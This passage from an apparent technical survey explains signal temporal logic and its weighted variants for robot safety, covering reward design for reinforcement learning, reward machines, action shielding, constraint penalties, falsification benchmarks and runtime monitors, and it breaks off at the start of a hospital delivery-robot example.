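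When the researchers added a little noise to the signals of one participant's fourth-ranked drive, the drive broke the rules and dropped to last place. They present this as an advantage, since the score reacts to a violation that a comparison of the raw signals might miss. But it also means the learned weights had ranked a drive near the top that satisfied the rules by a very thin margin. A planner that uses such weights also needs a minimum margin.

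### From learned weights to planned drives

The group's project page, *Safe Preference Learning*, lists another 2024 work, which aims to generate safe, personal and natural driving. It combines weights learned from comparisons with recordings of the person's own driving. The planner keeps the formula's score positive and balances it against the distance from the recorded drive.

The recordings were necessary because, when the planner maximised the weighted score alone, the car slowed down or steered towards the edge of its lane to get further from the pedestrian. The weights came from a person's choices between ordinary drives, but the planner searched for a high score among drives that nobody had recorded.

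Four people tried the full system on a desktop simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Three preferred the drive planned with strong emphasis on their learned preferences to one planned with weak emphasis. But three of the four also preferred their own recorded drive to the planned one, because it felt smoother. The planner used a simplified linear model of the car, and the simulated car could not follow the resulting path exactly, which may explain the jerky motion. In all of these studies, people judged recorded or planned drives, and none trained a driving policy on the learned score.

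## Controllers trained by reinforcement learning on temporal-logic scores

In reinforcement learning, a controller (called a policy) acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected sum of rewards over a run. The algorithm needs many trial runs but no model of how the system moves.

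The robustness score of an STL formula is a poor reward for reinforcement learning because it depends on the whole trajectory, whereas the algorithms are designed for rewards that depend only on the current state and action. If a robot must visit region A and then region B, for example, its best action depends on whether it has already visited A, which cannot be determined from its position alone. The score is also available only at the end of a run, so a 100-step run yields one number as feedback on 100 actions. Because of locality, that number may depend on a single instant. Smooth scores spread the feedback over more moments but still depend on the whole trajectory.

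Rewarding the controller at every step with the score of the run so far provides earlier feedback but distorts it. Under an "always" rule, a robot that passes a metre too close at step 10 of 100 receives −1 at each of the remaining 90 steps, so its total penalty is nine times what it would be for the same mistake at step 90.

### Memory and moving regions

One remedy is to give the policy a memory, for example by adding recent states to its input. With a 100-step window, the policy for a drone with 12 state variables takes 1,200 inputs instead of 12. Some formulas need much less memory. For "always[0,7] eventually[0,3] (x > 0)", the policy can work out how soon it must act from a count of the steps since x was last positive. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) point out in *TGPO* that earlier methods with stored histories or progress flags handle at most two layers of temporal operators.

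In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) first construct a tube, a moving region such that every trajectory inside it satisfies the formula. They then train the policy using the tube instead of the formula. If the tube is round, the reward at each step is proportional to the tube's radius minus the robot's distance from the tube's centre. The policy's only inputs are the robot's state and the time.

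The guarantee covers trajectories that never leave the tube, but the reward does not force the robot to stay inside it. Suppose the radius is 1 and a run lasts 35 steps. A robot that stays 0.9 from the centre throughout collects a total reward of 3.5. A robot that follows the centre exactly except for one step at a distance of 3 collects 34 − 2 = 32. The rectangular version adds up the margins in all dimensions, so a robot can receive a positive reward while outside the tube in one of them.

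### Timed subgoals

The formula "eventually[0,160] A and eventually[0,160] B" leaves the time of each visit open. TGPO (Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization), the method of Meng and colleagues, fixes these times first, for example A at step 35 and B at step 120. The reward can then measure the distance to the next region at every step. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw schedules for the open times. Some are random, some come from a list of the best so far, and some come from a search guided by the critic, a network that predicts future reward.
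2. Run the policy on these schedules. Its extra inputs are the schedule, the time, the number of completed subgoals, and flags for any forbidden region it has entered.
3. Update the policy and the critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm.

After training, the critic also selects the schedule that the policy follows.

An experiment on the simplest system, a point moving in a plane, shows how much each component contributes. "Score" here means the plain STL score at the end of the run.

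| Reward | Extra inputs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | time and flags | 11.7% |
| Score, penalty for forbidden regions | time and flags | 46.9% |
| Score, penalty, bonus per subgoal | time and flags | 49.8% |
| Score, penalty, distance to subgoal | time and flags | 84.6% |
| Score, penalty, distance to subgoal | time | 47.5% |
| Score, penalty, distance to subgoal | none | 11.4% |
| All terms | all | 89.0% |

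The score alone fails even with the memory in place, and the better reward fails without the memory.

The main comparison used five simulated systems: the moving point, a wheeled robot, a robot arm, a drone and a four-legged robot. Each had ten tasks, half of them with deeper nesting. Meng and colleagues trained every method with seven random seeds and tested it from 512 starting states. The baselines were a recurrent network with the robustness score as its reward, a random search over policies, gradient descent on a differentiable score, and two methods that store history or flags. On the moving point, TGPO succeeded in 87.5 percent of runs and the best baseline in 84.1 percent. On the drone and the four-legged robot, TGPO succeeded in 86.5 and 61.6 percent of runs, while most baselines stayed below 10 percent. The baselines had an advantage in the test because they kept the highest-scoring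 of ten attempts from each starting state, while TGPO had only one attempt.

These success rates count a missed deadline and an entry into a forbidden region as the same failure, although the difference matters for a safety rule. The reward can even favour entering the region over missing the deadline. On most of the systems, each step after such an entry subtracts 3 points and each completed subgoal adds 20. Suppose a robot can reach its last subgoal in time only by crossing a forbidden region four steps before the end. Crossing adds 20 points and subtracts about 12, so these two terms favour crossing.

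TGPO does not handle "or", the operator whose wSTL weights express a preference between routes. Meng and colleagues also exclude "always eventually" formulas, and they tested formulas with at most five times left open.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small state machine that tracks progress through a task and gives a reward when it changes state. For "fetch the key, then open the door", it has one state for each stage. The policy receives the machine's current state as an input, so the reward again depends only on information available to the policy.

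In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) write the reward machine by hand and use STL formulas to trigger its transitions. They compared this method with plain PPO on the key-and-door task in grid worlds of seven sizes, training five agents per method and size. On the 12-by-12 grid, the average reward was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without it. These averages and their standard deviations are what one test episode per agent would give if all five agents with the machine opened the door and only one of the five without it did. At 7 by 7, the methods did equally well. The difference on large grids is convincing, but five episodes per method are too few to establish a precise success rate. Plain PPO also received no reward for picking up the key, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of STL from that of rewarding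 an intermediate step.

A second test shows how STL can catch a policy that exploits its reward. A cart with an upright pole had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some policies kept collecting 2 points per step and never crossed to B. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues added a second machine that ends the episode when the cart has stayed on the left for 300 steps, a condition they wrote as "eventually[100,200] always[0,300] (x < 0)". All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some runs without the formula had stopped at about 800.

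*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) derives a reward machine from the formula automatically. For example, a rule might require a robot to eventually settle in a region and, whenever it leaves, return within 1 second. Each departure starts a timer. One branch of the machine checks whether the robot returns before the timer runs out, and another detects further departures. The list of running timers serves as the policy's memory and is far smaller than a full history. In the experiments, it held up to 50 entries. If the list is full when a new obligation arises, the machine drops that obligation and the policy permanently loses its reward.

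The machine also accounts for margins by treating each measurement as slightly noisy. In one example, a robot 0.1 inside the region's edge counts as inside with probability 0.6. A policy that stays well inside therefore receives more reward.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. A return below 1 guarantees much less. When an "and" creates two obligations, the machine splits the reward equally between them, so a policy that always meets one but always breaks the other can earn about 0.5 without ever satisfying the formula.

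The tests used five standard simulated systems, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. The signal had to exceed 3, later fall below −3, and stay between −6 and 6 throughout. A harder version also required the signal to return to the central region within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The baselines received the plain STL score at every step and represented the past with either a recurrent network or the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values.

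On the easier version, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1, and the baselines kept up with it on only one robot arm. On the harder version, the baselines did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near the optimum. Bozkurt and colleagues present these results as learning curves, without a table of final rates. They also smoothed the curves with a filter that takes the highest value in each window, which makes every method look somewhat better than it was. The baselines did not include TGPO, so its success rates are not comparable with the reward machine's.

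(Two printed definitions need correcting before anyone implements them. The score for "and" has a maximum where it should have a minimum, and the two conditions for the central region contradict each other.)

### A sound score can have a misleading average

Soundness applies to each trajectory separately, but training maximises the average score over many trajectories. A high average does not imply that all of them, or even most, satisfy the formula.

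Suppose a robot must always stay at least 2 metres from people, and each run is scored by its closest approach minus 2 metres. Under policy P, the closest approach is 12 metres in 90 percent of runs and 1 metre in the other 10 percent, so the average score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9. Under policy Q, the closest approach is always 3 metres, so every run scores +1. Training on the average score selects P, even though only Q always obeys the rule. P would still be selected if it broke the rule in 80 percent of its runs, because its average would be 1.2.

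Bozkurt and colleagues give this as their reason for maximising the probability of satisfaction instead of the expected score. Averages can also hide how severe violations are. In their evaluation, they replace negative scores with zero before averaging so that a few very bad runs do not dominate, but a near miss then counts the same as a crash.

Weights can make the problem worse. Under the multiplied-weight score of Karagulle and colleagues, a weight of 3 on the distance requirement raises P's average from 8.9 to 26.7 and Q's from 1 to 3, so the gap between them grows from 7.9 to 23.7. With only one requirement, the ranking stays the same, but the larger gap can outweigh other terms in the reward, such as a penalty for energy use.

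With two requirements, a weight can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the robot must also dock, and it stays at least 5 metres from people, a margin of 3, in every run without a violation.

| Policy | Docking margin | Runs that pass a metre too close | Average, equal weights | Average, docking weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.0 m | none | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Hurried | 1.2 m | 10% | 0.98 | 2.06 |

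The docking margin determines the score of a successful run, so doubling its weight doubles those scores, while violations still count as −1. A designer who doubles the weight only to get more accurate docking therefore makes the hurried policy the higher-scoring one.

Increasing the weight on the distance requirement helps but never removes the problem. With a weight of 10 on distance and 1 on docking, the hurried policy still scores higher if it passes too close in at most 1.7 percent of runs. The normalised-weight score also helps by reducing positive margins on an important requirement and amplifying its violations. But even with 99 percent of the weight on distance, and no other requirement determining the score, policy P scores higher than Q if P breaks the rule in 8 percent of its runs.

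### Limits on the violation rate and the worst runs

A designer can instead limit how often the policy may violate the formula. A limit of 1 percent rules out policy P and allows Q whatever the weights are, because weights do not affect whether the formula is satisfied. Training can then maximise the weighted score among the policies that meet the limit.

A limit that allows violations on 1 percent of runs is weaker than a hard constraint on every run. A fleet that makes 20,000 trips a day could break the rule on 200 of them. The limit also does not distinguish violations by severity, so all 200 could be collisions.

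Limiting tail risk takes the severity of violations into account. A common measure is the average score over the worst fraction of runs. For the worst 10 percent, this average is −1 for policy P and +1 for Q, so requiring it to be positive excludes P. For the worst 20 percent, half of P's runs score −1 and half score +10, so P averages 4.5 and again scores higher than Q. The fraction therefore has to be as small as the violation rate the designer will tolerate. If the average over the worst 1 percent is positive, fewer than 1 percent of runs violate the formula. Estimating that average takes many runs, since only ten of every 1,000 fall in the worst 1 percent.

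### Penalties that adapt during training

Policies have many parameters, so an algorithm cannot simply list them all and discard those that exceed the limit. A common approach is Lagrangian relaxation, which subtracts a penalty for violations and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. If p is the violation rate and the limit is 1 percent, the algorithm alternates between two updates:

- improve the policy on its average reward minus λ · (p − 0.01);
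- raise λ if p is above 0.01 and lower it otherwise, but never below zero.

The designer no longer has to guess the penalty λ. For policies P and Q, with the average score as the reward, Q becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 79, a value so large that few designers would have started with it. If λ starts at zero and each update adds 10 · (p − 0.01), λ grows by 0.9 per update while the algorithm uses P and passes 79 after 88 updates.

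In the same example, the algorithm keeps alternating between P and Q. Once it switches to Q, λ falls by 0.1 per update, and after three updates P is the better choice again. P is in use about a tenth of the time, so the violation rate averaged over training is 1 percent, as intended. But a designer who stops training while P is in use deploys a policy that violates the rule in 10 percent of runs. Real policies change more gradually, so the swings are usually smaller, though the deployed policy still needs its own test after training.

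What the constraint measures also matters. If it requires an average score above 0.5 instead of a low violation rate, policy P meets it easily and λ stays at zero.

Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Ikemoto and Ushio that applies Lagrangian relaxation to STL constraints and gives the policy a segment of its history as memory. Because the method handles the constraints through a penalty, it does not use the score as the main reward, but the policy still needs memory.

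### Filtering the policy's actions

A policy trained with penalties must violate a constraint before it can learn to avoid doing so. In a simulator, violations only use computing time, but a real robot could hurt someone. Shielding places a filter between the policy and the robot to change an action before it can lead to a violation.

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, apply this to tasks with deadlines and moving targets. The filter calculates how much time the robot can spare:

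spare time = time left − worst-case distance to the target / guaranteed speed.

The worst-case distance is how far away the target would be if it moved away at its top speed until the deadline. The guaranteed speed is the robot's top speed minus the largest possible disturbance. Suppose a charger is 9 metres away and can move at 0.6 metres per second, the robot's guaranteed speed is 1.5 metres per second, and 20 seconds remain. The worst-case distance is 9 + 0.6 × 20 = 21 metres, which takes 14 seconds, so the robot has 6 seconds to spare. The policy can explore as long as there is enough spare time. When spare time runs low, the filter adds the smallest correction that gets the robot to the charger on time. With several targets, the filter finds a feasible order and follows the most urgent deadline.

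The reward does not include the formula. In both simulated tests, the reward was for reaching and monitoring a goal region. Each episode lasted 300 steps.

| Task | Episodes that satisfied the formula during training |
|---|---|
| Visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps | 99.56% |
| Reach two randomly moving targets in set time windows, stay 10 steps at each, and visit a moving charger in every window of 110 steps | 95.2% |

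These rates cover the whole of training, including the early episodes in which an unfiltered policy would act almost at random. Yüksel and colleagues compared their method only with the same algorithm, soft actor-critic, without the task. That baseline earned more reward because it never had to leave the goal region. They did not test another filter or a penalty method.

Failures occur because the filter may relax its condition when the robot cannot move fast enough. In the first test, the robot then reached a charger slightly late, and most failures in the second test were of the same kind. A theorem bounds the delay in terms of the relaxation, but the filter sets the relaxation as it runs, so the designer does not know the longest possible delay in advance.

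Neither test included a rule to keep away from anything, so the 99.56 percent is evidence about meeting deadlines but not about avoiding collisions. A late visit to a charger may be harmless, but a robot that has already come too close to something cannot satisfy a distance rule later. Although the policy learns without a model, the filter uses one that assumes the robot can immediately move in any direction, which excludes cars, and requires known limits on the robot's speed and on the disturbance.

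A filter checks the actions in each run separately, so averaging scores across runs does not affect its checks. A designer could therefore split the specification into a hard safety formula, which the filter enforces, and weighted preferences, whose score is used to train the policy. The filter would have to stay in place after training, because a policy whose mistakes were always corrected may never have learned to avoid them.

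### Policies trained with weights

TGPO, the tube reward, both kinds of reward machine and the shielding method all use unweighted STL. Their results show that a policy can learn temporal tasks but are not evidence that weights help. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use numerical weights, but they multiply the reward of each whole machine by its weight and then add the results. In this sum, a bonus for speed can cancel a penalty for a near collision. The sign condition of wSTL rules out such cancellation within a single trajectory's score.

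*Temporal Logic Guided Motion Primitives for Complex Manipulation Tasks with User Preferences* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early use of weighted temporal logic in policy learning. It adds weights to truncated linear temporal logic, which has scores like STL's but no time bounds. This logic suits tasks in which only the order of steps matters, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. Only "and" and "or" have weights, and the score is the normalised-weight score of Mehdipour and colleagues, with smooth functions replacing the minimum and maximum.

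The policy is a motion primitive, a formula that pulls the robot towards a goal along a path whose shape depends on adjustable parameters, ten per dimension in these tests. The training is a black-box search, which uses only the total cost of each run:

1. Draw 20 random variations of the current parameters.
2. Generate the path for each variation and compute its cost.
3. Average the variations, giving those with a low cost more influence, and start again from the result.

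In one simulation, the robot had to pass through region A or region B on the way to its goal while avoiding an obstacle. It went through A when A had a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1, and through B when the weights were swapped. Each search took about 8 seconds. Wang and colleagues also had a robot arm carry a chemical reagent to a rack. The shorter route crossed a person's workspace, so they gave the other route the larger weight, and the arm took that route. They report no success rates for either task.

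The weights have less influence here than the two examples suggest. The cost is minus the score while the score is negative, and zero once it is positive. All paths with a positive score therefore have the same cost, and the weights matter only until the search finds one. If a path misses regions A and B by the same distance and A has the larger weight, the search moves towards A. But if a random variation satisfies the whole task through B first, its cost is zero and the cost no longer favours A. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they look for a satisfying trajectory, not the one with the highest score. For the reagent, the weight makes the route away from people more likely but does not guarantee it, as a rule to stay out of the workspace would.

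Little or no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to train a policy on wSTL itself. The wSTL papers by Karagulle and colleagues from those years, and *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, fit weights to recorded signals without training a controller. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) trains a policy with PPO, but its formulas have no weights.

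*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds an STL formula to the inputs of π0.5, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. A drone told to circle a table can then also receive a minimum distance or a deadline. The model first learns to imitate flights that satisfy a given formula, then learns from pairs of similar flights, one that clearly satisfies the formula and one that clearly violates it. In simulation, this raised the share of flights that satisfied the formula by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points over the original model, which did not receive the formula, and lowered success on the written task by at most 1.8 points.

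Logic-VLA represents a formula as a graph whose nodes record the operator, the time bounds, the measured quantity and the threshold. The nodes could also record weights. The training pairs would have to change as well, because weights never affect whether a flight satisfies the formula. To learn what the weights mean, the model would need pairs in which both flights satisfy the formula, or both violate it, and one has a higher weighted score.

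## Testing and monitoring a trained controller

A policy with a high average score may still break its rules in some situations. Falsification is a search for those situations, usually in a simulator. The tester leaves the controller as it is and varies what it cannot control, such as its starting position, the movements of people nearby and the disturbances. Each choice w produces one run with the score ρ(w), and an algorithm tries to

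minimise ρ(w) over all permitted w

until it finds a run with a negative score.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. An input consists of seven throttle values and three brake values, spread evenly over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 and the score is 0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and the score is −0.21. The search can use the first run's small positive score as a sign that a failure is close.

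Search algorithms differ in how they choose the next run. The method in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (2018) uses locality. It finds the moment that sets the score, approximates the system up to that moment with linear equations, and calculates a small change to the starting state and inputs that should lower the score. If the score falls, the next change is larger; otherwise it is smaller.

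Other tools fit a fast approximate model, called a surrogate, to the runs so far. They search the surrogate for an input that causes a failure, then try that input on the full simulator. FReaK, which appears in the results below, uses a linear surrogate and an MILP solver. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) instead learns differential equations and searches them with optimal control.

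Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a language model to propose the inputs. When the prompt contained only numbers, a small model needed 25.2 simulations on average to make the car break the speed limit, and it failed in one of ten attempts. Adding the formula and names such as "throttle" to the prompt reduced the average to 1.4 simulations, and the model succeeded every time.

### How weights redirect the search

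Weights never change which runs count as failures, but they change which requirement a falsifier tries to violate first. The robot from the first section passed a person with a margin of 0.4 and docked with a margin of 0.3. Under plain STL, docking sets the score, so a falsifier looks for ways to make the robot miss its dock. If the designer gives distance a weight of 4 and docking a weight of 2, distance sets the score instead, and the falsifier looks for ways to make the robot pass too close to a person.

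| Score | Distance | Docking | The search attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL | 0.40 | 0.30 | docking |
| Normalised weights | 0.13 | 0.20 | distance |
| Multiplied weights | 1.60 | 0.60 | docking |

Only the normalised-weight score directs the search towards violating the more important requirement. With multiplied weights, a larger weight on distance makes the search less likely to target a close pass. A tester can avoid this problem by searching for a violation of each requirement separately, because violating any one of the requirements joined by "and" violates the combined specification.

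Separate searches do not help with an "or", since all its parts must fail in the same run. One benchmark rule for the car requires that if the engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. The score is

max( highest engine speed − 3,000, 35 − highest car speed in the first 4 seconds ).

If the engine reaches 3,400 and the car reaches 30, the score is max(400, 5) = 400. Raising the car's speed to 34 brings the run closer to a violation but leaves the score at 400. Multiplying the engine part by a weight of 0.01 changes the original score to max(4, 5) = 5, so raising the car's speed now lowers it.

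Falsification researchers call this the scale problem and usually solve it without weights. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) uses an algorithm that tries the parts of the formula and spends more simulations on whichever part looks more promising. In tests, rescaling a signal had little effect on the algorithm. The tool ForeSee scores one chosen chain of sub-formulas numerically and treats the other sub-formulas as true or false, so it never compares engine speed with car speed.

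Averaging over time can also help the search. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) shows that an additive score can differ between two runs with the same smallest margin, which gives the search more information.

### Failures in neural-network controllers

The yearly ARCH competition compares falsification tools on shared models. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight tools, none of which uses wSTL. Each tool had ten attempts per requirement, each with up to 1,500 simulations.

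Two of the models have neural-network controllers. One controller moves a levitating magnet to a reference position r. If the position error exceeds 0.005 + 0.03·|r|, it must fall back within that tolerance in at most 2 seconds and stay there for 1 second. An easier version of the rule replaces 0.03 with 0.04, so at r = 2 the tolerance grows from 0.065 to 0.085. The other controller, a recurrent network, runs a steam condenser whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35.

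The table gives the number of attempts that found a failure and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those attempts. FReaK did not take part in 2026, so its figures come from Khandait (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*. The language model of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had only 100 simulations per attempt.

| Method | Magnet | Magnet, wider tolerance | Condenser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 of 10 (38.6) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
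| ForeSee | 10 of 10 (72.9) | 9 of 10 (326.1) | 0 of 10 |
| Bayesian optimisation (ConBO-LS) | 10 of 10 (366.9) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| FReaK, 2025 | 10 of 10 (2.0) | 10 of 10 (30.9) | 10 of 10 (45.1) |
| Language model | 1 of 10 (97.0) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Random sampling found the magnet's failures faster than two of the guided searches, so a tester should always include it as a baseline. The ranking depends on the form of the input. When the reference position had to consist of three constant segments, random sampling needed 277.2 simulations, more than any of the five other methods with results. ATheNA needed the fewest, 52.9. It uses a weighted average of the STL score and a hint from an engineer, and the hint had 80 percent of the weight on this task. The engineers wrote these hints after studying how each model works, which takes much more effort than running a standard search.

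Random sampling and two guided tools found no failures on another magnet requirement, but the language model found one with its first simulation in all ten attempts. A smaller model did the same with a prompt that contained neither the formula nor the signal names, so an obvious guess, such as the middle of every range, probably causes the failure.

### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search does not prove that a controller is safe. In 2026, random sampling and four tools found no failure in the condenser controller, even though random sampling alone used 15,000 simulations. The year before, FReaK had found a failure in every attempt, after 45 simulations on average.

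The same tool can also give different results from year to year. According to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), FReaK could not falsify the competition's aircraft model in 2024 but needed one simulation to do so in 2025.

Random runs can be used to bound the failure rate. If 1,500 independent runs contain no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.2 percent with 95 percent confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure in at least 95 percent of such tests. As a rule of thumb, the bound after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of runs. It holds only if situations occur about as often in simulation as in real use. Runs from a guided search do not support such a bound, because the algorithm does not draw them independently.

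Part-X, the only competing algorithm that gives statistical bounds, divides the input space into regions and estimates the share of the space that leads to failure. For the aircraft model, it found no failures and its 95 percent bounds were both zero, although ConBO-LS found failures in all ten attempts. For a chain of five cars, Part-X found failures in nine of ten attempts, but both bounds were still zero. The failing regions were presumably too small to affect the estimate.

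Reported failures also need checking. The competition's organisers rerun failing inputs in a separate program, which could not confirm some results from a tool that samples the signal only at widely spaced points. A failure in the simulator may also be impossible on the real machine if the simulator lets, say, a person change direction instantly.

### Score bounds during a run

While the system operates, a monitor has received only part of the signal, but it can calculate the run's lowest and highest possible final scores.

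Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 metres from a person for five steps, numbered 0 to 4, and the distance can change by at most 1.2 metres per step. The margin at each step is the distance minus 2 metres, and the monitor bounds the smallest margin over all five steps before the run ends. The upper bound is the smallest margin so far, since the remaining steps can lower a minimum but cannot raise it. The lower bound is the smallest margin the full run would have if the distance shrank by 1.2 metres at every remaining step.

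| After step | Distance | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | −1.8 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.8 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

After three steps, the distance could fall to 1.7 metres at step 3 and 0.5 metres at step 4, so the score will lie between −1.5 and 0.9. Without the limit on how fast the distance changes, the lower bound would stay at −2 until the last step, because the monitor could not rule out a collision.

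Time weights multiply each seen or assumed margin by its factor. The bounds after the same three steps are:

| Time weights | Normalised-weight score | Multiplied-weight score |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | −0.10 to 0.72 | −1.5 to 2.7 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −0.50 to 0.72 | −7.5 to 2.7 |

For example, the worst margin at step 4 is −1.5. That step has a normalised weight of 1/15 under the first set of weights, which gives −0.10, and 5/15 under the second, which gives −0.50. An alarm that sounds when the lower bound falls below −0.2 would therefore sound only with the second set, although the robot and the person are in the same situation. The weights do not change the signs of the bounds, so only a threshold of zero means the same under any weights. A monitor for a safety rule should use the unweighted score, whose bounds are in metres.

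This method relies on the score never falling when a margin grows. Gilpin and colleagues' averaging maximum does not have this property, so the true score may exceed the bounds obtained by inserting the extreme margins.

### When to sound the alarm

For an "always" rule, the upper bound becomes negative only when the violation happens. An alarm at that point helps explain an accident but comes too late to protect the person. An alarm on a negative lower bound can sound when no violation follows. In the run above, it would have sounded from step 0 to step 3, although the robot never broke the rule, and operators soon ignore an alarm like that.

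Deadlines are easier to monitor. If a robot is 5 metres from its dock with three steps left and can cover at most 1.4 metres per step, it will end at least 0.8 metres away. The docking zone has a radius of 0.5 metres, so the upper bound on robustness is −0.3, and the operator learns three steps ahead that the robot will miss the deadline.

An alarm for a distance rule must sound early enough for braking to help. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react, and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. It stops after 1.2 seconds and 0.7 metres. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in that time. To stop 2 metres from the person, the robot must start reacting when they are 2 + 0.7 + 1.8 = 4.5 metres apart. If the person keeps walking after the robot stops, the rule is still broken, and no alarm can prevent this because the robot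 does not control the person. The action filter of Yüksel and colleagues makes a similar worst-case calculation but corrects the action itself.

### Predicting the rest of the run

Worst-case bounds are often too wide because people rarely walk straight at a robot at full speed. A monitor can instead predict the rest of the signal, for example with a neural network, and compute the score of the completed signal. Conformal prediction, a general statistical method, adds a margin for the prediction error:

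1. Record some runs that played no part in training the predictor, for example 199.
2. At the same point in each run, compare the predicted score with the actual final score and note by how much the prediction was too high.
3. Sort these errors from lowest to highest and take the 190th as the correction C. In general, with K runs and an error rate δ, take the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
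4. During operation, subtract C from the predicted score and sound the alarm if the result is negative.

If C is 0.35 metres, a predicted score of 0.6 is corrected to 0.25 and the monitor raises no alarm. A predicted score of 0.3 is corrected to −0.05 and triggers the alarm. The actual score falls below the corrected prediction in at most 5 percent of runs. This holds no matter how poor the predictor is, because a worse predictor makes C larger, which leads to more false alarms.

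The 5 percent limit on missed violations is a fraction of all runs, not of the runs that contain a violation. If a robot breaks its distance rule in 2 percent of runs, a monitor that never sounds an alarm misses a violation in only 2 percent of runs and so meets the limit. The limit therefore has to be far below the violation rate. A limit of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 recorded runs.

The guarantee also covers only a single check at a fixed time. A monitor that checks 100 times per run and wants a 5 percent error rate for the whole run can allow each check an error rate of 0.05 percent, which takes 1,999 recorded runs. It needs fewer if it records the largest error in each run and computes one correction from those errors. In either case, the new runs must resemble the recorded ones, so a correction computed from quiet weekday corridors has no guarantee during a fire drill.

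### Requirements that fit

STL suits requirements on quantities that instruments can measure, with a limit and a time that people can agree on:

- The robot keeps 2 metres from people while it carries a hot load.
- The gripper's force stays below 20 newtons, apart from peaks of less than 0.1 seconds.
- If a motor exceeds 80 degrees, it cools to below 70 within 5 minutes.
- The condenser's pressure stays between 87 and 87.5.

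Other harms have no agreed measurement. A robot that follows someone down a corridor may frighten them, but no sensor measures fright. An engineer can write a substitute rule, such as not staying within 3 metres behind the same person for more than 10 seconds. The policy may then learn to follow people at 3.1 metres. Neither falsification nor monitoring will detect this problem, because both check whether the robot satisfies the formula, not whether it frightens people.

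A predicate can also be clear while the measurement behind it is unreliable. "Distance to the nearest person" usually comes from a perception system that first has to recognise a person. If its distance error is at most 0.3 metres, requiring a measured distance of at least 2.3 metres ensures a true distance of at least 2 metres. But if the system misses the nearest person, it measures the distance to someone further away, or returns infinity, and the monitor reports an excellent score just before a collision. No buffer covers this error, and averaging over camera frames helps little, because a detector that misses someone in dark clothing in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

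In a simulator, the tester can avoid the problem by scoring the run with the true positions while the controller receives the detector's output. The search can then find runs that fail because of perception errors. A real robot has only its sensor data, so the monitor needs a source that does not depend on recognising people, such as a laser scanner that measures the distance to any object.

Finally, an STL formula, with or without weights, is evaluated on one run at a time. It cannot express "the probability of a collision is below one in a million per hour", since a single run either contains a collision or does not. Tumova and colleagues list other logics for this purpose, including probabilistic STL, a version built on risk constraints, and a branching-time logic for robots with imprecise sensors. An STL formula also cannot compare runs, so it cannot express "the robot gives wheelchair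 users as much room as other people". It can only set the same minimum distance for everyone.

### A delivery robot near people

Suppose a hospital wants its delivery robot to "slow down near people". After discussion, the staff agree that "near" means within 2 metres, "slow" means at most 0.3 metres per second, and the robot has 1 second to slow down. With d for the distance to the nearest person and v for the robot's speed, a first attempt for a one-minute trip is

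always[0,59] ( d ≥ 2 or eventually[0,1] (v ≤ 0.3) ).

This has a loophole. A robot that slows down for an instant once a second and speeds up in between satisfies the formula while it races past a patient. A search for failures would not reveal the mistake, because such a run has a positive score. The engineer has to write a few good and bad runs by hand and check that their scores have the right signs. A better formula is

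always[0,59] ( eventually[0,1] (d ≥ 2) or always[1,1] (v ≤ 0.3) ).

The rule requires that in every one-second window, either the person is at least 2 metres away at some point or the robot is slow at the end. The robot can obey this rule even if somebody walks up to it, whereas it cannot always obey the 2-metre rule.

Here is part of a run, sampled every half second:

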